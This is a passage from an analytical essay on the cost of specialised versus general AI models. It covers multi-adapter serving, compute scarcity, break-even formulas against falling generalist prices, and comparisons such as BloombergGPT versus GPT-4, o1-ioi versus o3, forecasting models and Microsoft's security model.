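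Other researchers have tried different ways to use spare capacity. *LLM-Mesh* (2025) proposes running small and medium-sized models on the CPUs that sit idle in many data centres, since recent CPUs include circuits for neural networks. A rarely used specialised model may therefore be cheapest to run on a general-purpose chip. *SageServe* (2025) forecasts demand by region and moves capacity to match. It used 25% fewer GPU-hours on a week of real traffic with over 10 million requests. *Prism*, a newer system from Yu, Qiao and colleagues, shares GPU memory among several models.

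Sharing a GPU between models reduces its idle time, but it doesn't let different models share a batch. When Aegaeon runs a model with only one request, it still reads all of that model's weights to generate each token.

### Many specialists on one base model

Adapters solve this problem for specialists that start from the same network, the base model. Because adapters leave the original weights alone, the GPU can read the base model once for the whole batch and then make a small correction for each request:

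output for request i = Wxᵢ + Bᵢ(Aᵢxᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the input from request i, W is a matrix of the base model, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ belong to the adapter for that request. One request might use an adapter for insurance letters while the next uses one for tax forms, but both use the same W.

A rank-16 adapter for all the matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has about 42 million weights and takes up 84 megabytes. If 64 requests each use a different adapter, the GPU reads an extra 0.084 gigabytes per token. This raises the cost from 8.5 to about 9.9 cents per million tokens. A specialist that runs alone with one request costs $2.70 per million tokens. The 64 adapters take up 5.4 gigabytes, whereas 64 complete networks would take up more than 1,000 gigabytes and need at least 13 GPUs.

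GPUs work best on large, regular calculations, so reading many small matrices quickly is harder than it looks from the arithmetic. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) uses a routine that handles the corrections for different adapters together. Its reported throughput was 12 times that of existing systems, with a delay of two milliseconds per token. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the adapters in the computer's main memory and copies to the GPU only those that current requests need. It could serve thousands of adapters from one GPU, with up to four times the throughput of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Both comparisons favoured the new systems, because the older ones had little or no support for batches with several adapters.

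A later system, *dLoRA* (2024), merges an adapter into the base model while most requests need that adapter, and separates the two when demand becomes more varied. Serving software now commonly supports multi-adapter batches. Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines note that vLLM and SGLang both offer them.

Sharing a base model removes most of the disadvantage of low demand. If a specialist gets only one request an hour, that request can join a batch full of requests for other specialists, and the specialist's owner pays for little more than the tokens it produces. According to Xiang and colleagues, fine-tuning services such as Thinking Machines' Tinker are making the number of models grow faster. Tinker trains adapters, so many of the new models could share a base.

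The method works only for specialists that share a base model. Alibaba's service includes networks from several families and models whose developers changed all the weights, and those can't share a batch. A company that moves to a better base model also has to retrain its adapters. The specialist is no smaller than its base, so it gets the generalist's volume but not the saving from a smaller network. A developer can recover part of that saving by choosing a small base, if enough other specialists use it.

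### One supply of chips and power

Anthropic can copy Claude's weights as often as it likes, but this year it has not had enough processors to meet demand. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter it had to buy another $5 billion of short-term capacity, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. It can't easily avoid such shortages by booking far more than it expects to need, because a developer that builds too much spends huge sums on capacity it doesn't use, as Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains.

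Electricity is scarce too. The head of a cloud company told the Wall Street Journal that customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026, as Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported in April.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that cheaper computing has not reduced total spending, because usage has risen faster than costs have fallen.

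Keeping a specialised model in GPU memory between requests ties up one of the scarcest parts of the chip. Epoch AI identifies two bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025: high-bandwidth memory, which holds a network's weights close to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins that memory to the processor. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

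An idle data centre also costs nearly as much as a busy one, because the owner pays most of the cost before the centre answers any questions. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt centre costs $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate.

Scarcity raises p, the GPU price in the formula for cost per token. A higher p raises every model's cost by the same percentage, so it doesn't change which of two models is cheaper. But it increases how much money a busy small model saves and how much an idle one wastes. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents that use efficient open models.

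## When does a specialised model repay what it cost to make?

A specialised chip pays for itself only if universal chips take long enough to catch up (premise 4). Similarly, an insurer that pays for a large generalist model to sort its letters would save money on every letter with a small specialist, but the generalist keeps getting cheaper. If the generalist's price falls fast enough, the insurer never recovers what it spent on the specialist.

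### The saving before the generalist catches up

Thompson and Spanuth's condition compares two hardware purchases, so it doesn't apply to a company that pays for each answer. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result, and uses their idea of comparing a fixed advantage with an alternative that keeps improving.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | the generalist's cost per task today |
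| r | the yearly rate at which that cost falls, for continuous decline |
| k | the specialist's cost per task, as a share of c |
| q | the number of tasks per year |
| F | the fixed cost of making the specialist |

After t years the generalist costs c × e^(−rt) per task, while the specialist still costs kc. The two are equal when e^(−rt) = k, so the generalist catches up after

t* = ln(1/k)/r

Until then, the insurer would have paid (qc/r)(1 − k) for the generalist, which is the area under its falling cost curve. The specialist costs kqc a year over the same period, or (qc/r) × k ln(1/k) in total. The difference is the saving:

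saving = (qc/r)(1 − k − k ln(1/k))

The specialist is worth making if this is more than F. The yearly bill, qc, is what a year of the generalist would cost at today's price.

Suppose the specialist costs a tenth as much per task as the generalist, so k is 0.1 and the second bracket is 0.67. If the generalist's price falls fivefold a year, r is ln 5, or 1.61. The generalist's price then matches the specialist's after about 17 months, by which time the specialist has saved 0.42 of a yearly bill. If the price falls tenfold a year, it matches after one year and the saving is 0.29. To break even, a specialist that costs $100,000 to make therefore needs a yearly bill of about $240,000 with the fivefold fall and $344,000 with the tenfold fall.

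Specialised chips had far more time to repay their cost. If performance per dollar improved by only 8% a year, the slower rate in Thompson and Spanuth's model, the generalist would need thirty years to catch up. The specialist would save 8.7 yearly bills in that time, so a yearly bill of $11,500 would be enough to repay the cost of making it.

Models have much lower fixed costs, however. A $30 million chip design with the same tenfold advantage repays its cost only if the yearly bill is at least about $3.4 million, even at the 8% rate. The $100,000 model needs only a tenth or a fourteenth of that bill, although its rival improves much faster. A specialist with both a high fixed cost and a fast-improving rival, such as Taalas's hard-wired chip, needs the largest bill. If the chip cost $30 million and the price of generalists fell fivefold a year, the yearly bill would have to be $72 million.

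Making the specialist even cheaper to run adds surprisingly little to the saving. *How we cut our AI costs by 90%, while growing exponentially* (Bloisi and Zempekakis, 2026) describes models that the technology group Prosus distilled for narrow, repetitive tasks. The first version of one model cut the cost of inference about tenfold, and a few more rounds of work made it 40 times cheaper than the original. If the generalist's price falls fivefold each year, this raises the saving from 0.42 to 0.55 of a yearly bill. Even a specialist that cost nothing to run would save only 0.62, because the generalist soon costs very little too.

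### How fast does the price fall?

Published estimates of r differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how quickly the cost of achieving a given test score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost of running each model on the whole set of questions by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest available price. Their main results exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year for the science questions in GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold for competition mathematics. For programming tasks the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it rests on 13 price points, and its 90% interval runs from a rise in cost to a 32-fold fall.

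Epoch AI's estimates are higher. In earlier work, with data up to early 2025, it tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a given score. That price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models because they write so many tokens that their price per token is misleading.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports a newer estimate for Epoch AI, that the cost of an answer has fallen 13-fold per year since 2023 on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Like Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, it covers the whole cost of an answer. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) cites OpenAI's o3, which could reach a certain score on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question,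 according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looked at the whole market instead of its cheapest models and found a much slower decline in prices. Zhu's statistical model estimates monthly changes in list prices per token for a given level of capability, which it derives from many benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, prices fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%). Some of the benchmarks may have leaked into training data, and leaving out the six most suspect ones reduces the estimated fall to about 29% a year.

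Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports rates similar to Zhu's. The price per token halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones.

The required bill varies widely between estimates. The table again assumes a specialist that costs $100,000 to make and a tenth as much per task to run as a general model.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Time to catch up | Saving, in yearly bills | Bill required |
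|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman, cost per question at a fixed score | 13-fold | 11 months | 0.26 | $383,000 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure | 10-fold | 1 year | 0.29 | $344,000 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure | 5-fold | 17 months | 0.42 | $240,000 |
| Du, cheapest class, per token | 1.9-fold | 3.7 years | 1.1 | $94,000 |
| Zhu, whole market, per token | 1.7-fold | 4.5 years | 1.3 | $76,000 |
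| Zhu, the same models over time | 1.07-fold | 33 years | 9.6 | $10,500 |

The last row shows that the prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year after release, so nearly all the progress came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price. A company that keeps using the same generalist model hardly benefits from this progress.

The estimates at a fixed score are in principle the right ones for a company that always switches to the cheapest adequate model, since c is the cost of doing a task well enough. But few companies switch every time. Each switch means testing the new model, and developers may have trained it to do well on the benchmarks that make it look like a bargain. According to Pplware, Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge both problems. A real company therefore probably experiences a lower rate than the top rows suggest.

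Different definitions don't fully explain the disagreement between the estimates. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability, which is close to what Epoch AI measures. That price fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level, whereas a fivefold fall would be 80%. Zhu's prices are per token and cover a later period, which may account for some of the gap. Zhu could not establish any decline in the cost per completed task, but the token counts came from a single date and covered too few models to test Epoch AI's result.

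How fast costs fall also depends on the difficulty of the task. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Epoch AI found that costs fall by 66% a quarter when models first reach a level of performance, but by 32% a quarter two years later. Generalists have been able to sort letters for years, so the slower rates are more relevant to the insurer. A bill of $79,000 would repay the specialist if costs fell 1.7-fold a year, but the bill would have to be $513,000 if they fell 31-fold. Specialists are therefore most likely to pay off on routine work, which is where Ceze and Bosch recommended them.

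The smooth curve in the formula also hides the risk that a specialised model could keep its whole advantage for a year and then lose most of it in a week. Half the total decline in Zhu's main index came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano came on sale. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

### Rebuilding the specialist

The insurer can replace its specialist before the generalist catches up by making a new one from a newer base model or a newer teacher. Bloisi and Zempekakis report that Prosus's specialists improve with every advance in frontier models.

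Suppose that every rebuilt specialist again costs a tenth as much per task as the generalist of its day. The saving is still the same fraction of the yearly bill, but the bill has shrunk. With prices falling tenfold a year and a constant number of letters, an insurer that starts with a bill of $1 million gets these results:

| Version | Yearly bill at its start | Saving | Gain if each version costs $100,000 | Gain if rebuilding costs $10,000 |
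|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $291,000 | $191,000 | $191,000 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $29,000 | −$71,000 | $19,000 |
| 3 | $10,000 | $2,900 | −$97,000 | −$7,100 |

Rebuilding the model may well cost less than building the first version, because the company already has the letters, the tests and the training program. That makes the second version worthwhile here, but not the third, because by then the generalist costs so little that the choice hardly matters.

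Each new version pays only if the bill at that moment satisfies

qc ≥ rF/(1 − k − k ln(1/k))

The right side stays the same as long as the cost of rebuilding does. On the left, c falls at rate r. If volume grows at rate g and the cost of rebuilding falls at rate f, the bill keeps up with that cost only when g + f is at least r. If prices fall fivefold a year, a company could meet this condition by sending five times as many tasks each year, cutting the cost of rebuilding to a fifth each year, or doing some of both. Otherwise, rebuilding eventually stops being worthwhile.

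Some companies do have that kind of growth. Prosus's token use grew 52-fold in a year, to 8.2 trillion a month, so its bill would have risen even if prices had fallen tenfold. But token use doesn't measure the number of tasks, and much of the growth may have come from new uses rather than more of the same narrow jobs. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Uber cut its cost per AI request by 34% and that its total AI cost has been flat since March, despite much heavier use.

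Cheaper processors also help a specialist by reducing its running cost without a rebuild. Gundlach and colleagues assume that computing of a given performance gets 30% cheaper each year. If the specialist's cost falls at that rate and the generalist's falls fivefold, the saving rises from 0.42 to 0.45 of a yearly bill. The gain is small because most of the generalist's fall in price comes from better models, not cheaper chips.

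### Costs that don't appear on the inference bill

The cost of running a model is easy to measure, but the cost of getting it working is much harder to measure. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) shows this problem in an experiment that involved no network training. Because the same prompt can lead different models into different mistakes, Nambiar adapted the instructions to each cheaper model, using a benchmark of banking tasks. One configuration also passed difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar then measured success and the full cost of inference on tasks that had not been used for the adaptation, with three different budgets.

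These costs leave out the developer's time, which is most of the fixed cost when there is no training run. Suppose a company spends $50,000 a year on inference and the price of generalists falls fivefold a year. With k at 0.07, the adapted model saves about $23,000 before the frontier model becomes as cheap to run. At an assumed $150 an hour, that pays for 154 hours of work, or just under four weeks. A team that takes two months loses money, even though the adapted model cuts the inference bill by 93%.

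The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, which for some tasks means paying people to judge them. Because the instructions suit one model, a developer may have to revise them when a better cheap model comes out.

Data can be expensive too. Gibson and Elmalaha's *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* describes a model with an effective 2 billion weights that Airbnb uses to check content against its rules on pricing and payment. Engineers fine-tuned it on hundreds of thousands of examples. At an assumed ten cents each, labelling 300,000 examples would cost $30,000, although a company that already moderates content may have many of the labels.

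Airbnb runs this specialist on a dedicated GPU, which costs the same whether it is busy or idle, while the owners of frontier models charge by the token. For this task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were cheaper below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute. At thousands of requests a minute, they cost about a hundred times as much as the GPU. So k varies with traffic, from above 1 for a specialist that few people use to as low as 0.01 for a busy one, for the same reason that large batches make tokens cheap.

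Gibson and Elmalaha compare only the cost of running the models, but at Airbnb's volume the savings could cover substantial other costs. If the GPU rents for $2 an hour, it costs about $17,500 a year, while a frontier model a hundred times as expensive would cost $1.75 million. With frontier prices falling fivefold a year, the specialised model would save about $1 million before the frontier model became as cheap to run. Few companies would need to spend that much on examples and engineers for one classifier. Gibson and Elmalaha still recommend a frontier model with a good prompt for tasks that have low volume or change from week to week.

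Maintenance continues for as long as the specialist is in use, because someone has to watch for new kinds of letters, repeat the tests and fix failures. In the formula, maintenance of M dollars a year has the same effect as raising k by M/(qc). With a fivefold yearly fall, maintenance of $20,000 a year raises the bill needed for the $100,000 specialist to break even from $240,000 to about $300,000.

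### Good enough for the task

The formula assumes that both models do the task well enough. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, points out that the cost of reaching a given score is finite only for a model that can reach it. If the specialised model can't sort the difficult letters, the insurer doesn't save 90% on them, because it has to pay someone to find and correct the model's mistakes or send those letters to a larger model at full price.

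A limit on response time can also favour the specialist. Airbnb needs an answer within 200 milliseconds, because its classifier decides whether content can appear on the site. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically took about 900 milliseconds, even on a low-thinking setting. Lower prices wouldn't make them faster, so Airbnb can't work out when it could replace its specialist just from when a general model becomes cheaper.

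Some work has no fixed quality threshold, because a better answer is always worth more. A company designing a drug or looking for security flaws may want the best model available, even if last year's model is now cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving a record score rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, while the cost of matching each earlier score fell. A specialist fixed at today's quality could lose such a customer well before t* to a generalist that costs more but does the job better.

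Comparing the specialist with the wrong rival can matter more than any of these refinements. The insurer may be using a flagship model that is far better than the job requires. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) puts mid-tier generalists at 90% of flagship capability for a sixth of the cost. If one of them sorts letters well enough, the insurer can switch to it without any training, so the specialist has to beat that model instead of the flagship. A specialist that costs a tenth as much as the flagship costs six tenths as much as the mid-tier model. With prices falling fivefold a year, it then needs a flagship bill of about $10 million, rather than $240,000, to repay $100,000.

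Prosus's accounts suggest that the simpler change, sending each request to a suitable model, often comes first. Bloisi and Zempekakis attribute half of the company's total saving to this and a fifth to distilled specialists. They also found that some models with a low price per token needed so many tokens or extra steps that they weren't cheaper per completed task. In one case, the most expensive reasoning setting cost 62% more and raised the success rate by half a percentage point.

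## What has happened when general and specialised models competed?

A specialist model saves money only if it does its job well enough. Premise 3, that generality imposes an overhead, suggests that a network using all its weights for one task should do better than a generalist of the same size, and that a smaller specialist might match the generalist. Direct comparisons support this in some fields and contradict it in others.

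### The argument from finite resources

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that a system with limited energy does better by learning a finite set of tasks than an infinite number, because the energy available for each task shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows. They expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to fold proteins less well than a system specialised for proteins. They see the same pattern in biology, where an organism that copes with many environments never has the ideal traits for any one of them.

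The paper doesn't reject broad training, though. It measures intelligence by how quickly a system learns a new task, and it recommends first acquiring generic knowledge from large amounts of unlabelled data. A developer who adapts a trained language model to insurance letters does much the same thing.

### What the "no free lunch" theorem covers

The paper's theoretical support is the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns an algorithm that looks for good values of an unknown function f by trying m different inputs. For any two such algorithms, a₁ and a₂:

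Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here d is the list of m values that an algorithm finds, and P is the probability of finding that list. The sum covers every possible function from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of outputs and gives each the same weight. The totals for the two algorithms are equal, so an algorithm that beats another on some functions must lose to it on others.

Wolpert had already proved a similar result about learning from examples. Suppose an insurer has four letters and knows that the first three are complaints. If every way of labelling the four is equally likely, the last letter is still as likely to be a complaint as not. A program that has learnt to answer "complaint" is therefore no more likely to be right about it than one that has learnt to answer "not a complaint".

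In practice, if the fourth letter resembles the other three, it is probably a complaint too. The theorem is still true, but its average gives equal weight to tasks that nobody has. Suppose each letter has 20 yes-or-no features. That gives about a million possible letters, and 2 to the power of 1,048,576 ways to label them. Programs less than a million bits long can produce fewer than one in 2 to the power of 48,576 of those labellings. The rest are essentially random lists, and doing badly on them doesn't make a model less useful.

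Real tasks also resemble each other. Letters, tax forms and contracts all use ordinary language, dates and sums, so training on one can help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that training on one task can also worsen performance on another when the two compete for the same weights or pull them in opposite directions, an effect called negative transfer. The theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions that suit its problems, and broad training can supply such assumptions as well as narrow training can. It doesn't establish whether the help or the harm between tasks is greater.

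The argument from finite energy doesn't depend on the theorem, but it does depend on the generalist and the specialist having the same budget. Suppose that learning to understand written English takes 100 units of training and learning each office job takes 1 more. Fifty separate specialists would need 5,050 units in total, while one generalist that does all fifty jobs would need 150. If fifty customers pool the money they would have spent on specialists, they can give the generalist more than thirty times the training it needs.

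Goldfeder and colleagues also cite generalists, such as DeepSeek's R1, whose weights are divided into groups called experts, as evidence that breadth requires specialisation inside the network. But these experts are trained together as parts of one network. The design also cuts the overhead in premise 3, which helps generalists compete with small specialists.

### Quality, cost and size

Claims that one kind of model has beaten the other often mix up three contests:

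| Contest | Competitors | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | specialists and generalists | the best result, at any cost |
| Cost | specialists and generalists | the lowest cost among models that do the job well enough |
| Size | large and small generalists | whether users need the larger model's extra ability |

A specialised model can produce worse results than a general one and still be the right choice for sorting letters. Most of Ceze's examples compare larger models with smaller ones, and none of the models in those comparisons is specialised.

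### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights. About half of its training text came from financial documents and the rest from general sources. The first results favoured specialisation. On public financial tests, BloombergGPT averaged about 63 points out of 100, compared with 54 for BLOOM, a multilingual general model with 176 billion weights.

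OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks before Bloomberg's announcement. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, cite a 2023 study by Li and colleagues in which GPT-4 outperformed BloombergGPT on specialised financial tasks. Li and colleagues' scores show a more mixed result, particularly when they include much smaller models trained for one test each:

| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the test |
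|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about company accounts | 43 | 76 | 69 |
| Classifying news headlines | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial contracts | 61 | 57 | 83 |

GPT-4's largest lead was on questions that required several steps of reasoning about text and tables. The best model for headlines was BERT, a small network from 2018 that was trained on general text and then fine-tuned on labelled headlines. BloombergGPT was much more expensive to train than BERT but was trained with far less computing than GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data, so it may have included the tests.

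Hasan and colleagues describe the relation between accuracy A, generality G and simplicity S with a formula:

S = 1 − (A^α + G^α)^β

At a fixed level of simplicity, a model can gain accuracy only by giving up generality. With α = 2 and β = 1, for example, a model with a simplicity of 0.5 could have an accuracy of 0.6 and a generality of 0.37. If its developer accepts a simplicity of 0.1, accuracy can rise to 0.7 and generality to 0.64. The formula is conceptual, but it describes what happened between BloombergGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI avoided the trade-off by building a much more complex and expensive model, though users still saw a simple text box.

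### A contest specialist lasts a few months

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a similar contest between two OpenAI models. OpenAI made the specialist, o1-ioi, by giving the general reasoning model o1 further reinforcement learning on programming problems. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, engineers designed a procedure that generated thousands of candidate programs, grouped those that produced the same outputs, and selected up to 50 to submit for each problem. The system scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field.

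OpenAI then tested o3, its next general reasoning model, on the same problems. o3 scored 396, enough for a gold medal, with the same limit on submissions but without the special procedure. On Codeforces, a website for programming contests, o3 reached a rating of 2,724, compared with 2,214 for o1-ioi. It had also learnt to check its work, for instance by writing a slow but simple program and comparing the answers with those of its faster one.

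The comparison isn't completely even. The specialist, o1-ioi, competed during the olympiad, while OpenAI tested o3 afterwards, and o3 had received much more reinforcement learning. But a company that builds a contest specialist has to compete with the next generalist, and o3 was ready within months. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi would also have won gold, with 362 points, so its main weakness was choosing which attempts to submit.

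### From formal proofs to ordinary English

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof had learnt by trying to prove millions of statements in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some problems, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

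A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, a gold-medal result. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. An experimental general reasoning model from OpenAI also scored 35, according to former medallists the company asked to grade its proofs.

The two years had different problems, so the increase from 28 to 35 isn't a precise measure of progress. Gemini also wasn't a pure generalist, because Google had given it extra training in mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some general advice about olympiad problems. Specialists improved too. Harmonic's Aristotle also solved five of the 2025 problems, and it writes its proofs in Lean, which has the advantage that a computer can verify them.

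General models have been through several more generations since then and remain very strong in mathematics and programming in 2026. Even Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), who want to replace large generalists with "societies" of small expert models, name mathematics and coding in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* as the fields where today's language models reason deeply. They attribute this to the formal rules that these fields already have. They hope to build similar structures for medicine and law, such as maps of how facts relate, and generate training examples from them.

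### Proteins and weather

Specialised models have done best in some sciences. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its second version learnt from structures that laboratories had already determined, and its design included assumptions about geometry and how related proteins evolve. In a 2020 competition to predict unpublished structures, its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

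That method was another protein program, so AlphaFold's victory doesn't show how a generalist with similar resources would have done. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, also complicates the argument for narrowness. It covers DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins, yet it was more accurate than many programs that specialise in one type of interaction, such as how a drug fits into a protein. All these molecules obey the same physics, so training on one kind can help with another.

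Weather forecasting has developed similarly. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learnt from 39 years of weather records. In 2023 it beat the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one TPU. But the European Centre's forecast came from a physical simulation run on a supercomputer, not from a general neural network. Microsoft's Aurora, published in *Nature* in 2025, trained on a wider variety of weather and climate data. Its developers then fine-tuned it to predict air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones.

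A language model has little need to compete with these systems directly, because it can run them as tools when a task requires a protein structure or a forecast.

### Time series

Forecasts of traffic or electricity use allow a more direct comparison, because general models now exist that can forecast any series of numbers. In *Assessing the Operational Viability of Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Soni, Das and Guduguntla (2026) took Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos, without further training, and compared them with models trained separately on each dataset. One of these specialised models was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and isn't a neural network.

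Each score below is a model's average error divided by the error of a forecast that repeats the last day or week, so lower is better.

| Data | Best generalist | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of electricity transformers | 1.046 (TimesFM 2.5) | 0.573 (XGBoost) |
| Road traffic | 0.482 (TimesFM 2.0) | 0.514 (XGBoost) |
| Exchange rates | 2.167 (TimesFM 2.5) | 2.460 (PatchTST) |
| Mixed daily series | 1.212 (Chronos) | 1.211 (DLinear) |

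The specialist clearly won on transformers, and the generalists narrowly won on traffic and exchange rates. But the winner depends on the measure. XGBoost had the lowest percentage error and root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, on all four collections. The generalists may also have seen the traffic, transformer and mixed data during their original training.

Soni and colleagues suggest that traffic follows similar daily and weekly patterns everywhere, whereas each electrical transformer has its own long-term patterns. XGBoost had learnt those patterns from the transformer's past data. It had also received calendar information and recent averages that its developers had selected. PatchTST and DLinear, which trained on the same traffic data without that information, did worse than all the general models. Some of the advantage of specialising therefore came from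 human knowledge about the data.

The specialised model, XGBoost, was much cheaper to run than the general model, TimesFM 2.0. XGBoost made about 9,300 forecasts a second on an ordinary CPU, while TimesFM made five on a GPU. But XGBoost needs enough past data to learn from. With only 48 hours of data from a traffic sensor, it failed to predict the daily peaks, whereas TimesFM detected the pattern.

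Soni and colleagues then tried dividing 5,089 series between the two kinds of model. They gave the generalists the 30% that suited them best and gave the rest to two specialists, PatchTST and DLinear. The average score was 0.970, compared with 0.989 for generalists alone and 1.178 for specialists alone. The mixed system cost 30% as much as using generalists for everything. The rules for dividing the series came from the same data, so results on new series may be somewhat worse.

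### Microsoft's security specialist

On 27 July 2026, Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a model that looks for security flaws in software. It has 137 billion weights and uses 5 billion of them per token. According to Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), it derives from the coding model MAI-Code-1-Flash, which derives from MAI-Thinking-1.

The company tested it on CyberGym, which Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* describes as more than 1,500 tasks from 188 software projects. In each task, a system receives a description of a known flaw and the unrepaired code, and has to demonstrate the flaw. Microsoft's *Optimizing the frontier* claims it led Anthropic's generalist Mythos by 12 percentage points at half the cost. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* says the combination also beat Gemini and GPT.

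The winning score of 95.95% belongs to MDASH, a system that combines several models (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Says New Cybersecurity AI Model Helps MDASH Score 95.95%*, 2026). The specialist handles up to 90% of the system's tasks, and OpenAI's generalist GPT-5.4 handles the hardest ones. A Microsoft executive put the specialist's share at roughly 95% of the work (Axios, *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers*, 2026). With either figure, a system that included a generalist was competing against another generalist.

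Microsoft reported the July score itself. On 28 July, CyberGym's public leaderboard still had the security company Wiz in first place with 90.9%, and listed Microsoft's May result of 88.4%. Microsoft had reported 96.55% in June, but that test counted any crash, even one caused by a flaw other than the one being tested. Microsoft didn't specify in its July announcement which rule it used, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the system has improved.

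The claim about cost is also hard to check. In its launch announcement, Microsoft compares the new combination with its own previous mixture of three OpenAI models, not with Mythos, and gives no token counts. A model that uses 5 billion weights per token may well save money on routine work. But when Microsoft tested the model alone with simple tools on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can produce working attacks, it scored zero in all three categories. In June, Microsoft's Taesoo Kim had said of MDASH that the model is one input and the system around it is the product.

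Kobsik reports that competition is shifting towards the software that divides work among models. Belova and colleagues propose societies of models that would also need such software, and they give that role to a small general-purpose model. The specialists in these societies would depend on a generalist to recognise which questions each should answer.

### An auction between agents

In Qi, Su and colleagues' *Economy of Minds* (2026), general and specialised agents competed for work in an artificial market. Each agent was a language model with a prompt describing when to act and what to do. At every step, the agents whose conditions applied entered an auction, and the highest bidder acted and paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it.

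Suppose one agent bids 2 and finds a company's annual report. Another bids 3, calculates the answer from the report and earns a reward of 10. The first agent pays 2 and receives the second's 3, so it gains 1, while the second gains 7. Payments thus pass backwards to agents that did useful preparation. Every agent also paid rent. Bankrupt agents disappeared, and new agents were based on the richest ones, with slightly different prompts.

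In a test of financial research, each specialist agent had one of four tools, such as a search of company filings. Qi and colleagues then added a generalist with all four, to see whether it would take over. Generalists multiplied briefly after about eleven tasks, but then only one remained. Two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents. The specialists' prompts had become precise, while the generalist's had accumulated broad instructions that were less useful in any particular situation.

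All the agents used the same network with the same frozen weights, so the experiment compared only their instructions. It shows that a general network may work better with narrow instructions, which gives some support for specialising through the prompt. It did not test whether a network with narrower training would do better.

The specialists' scores as a group varied too. In the financial test, they averaged 52.5%, compared with 45% for a single agent with all the tools. On a set of mathematics problems, their best run reached 57%, above the 51.9% officially reported for the same network working alone, but their average was 43.9%. The specialists also had to work with very short answers, which the single agent didn't.

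### Businesses move to smaller generalists

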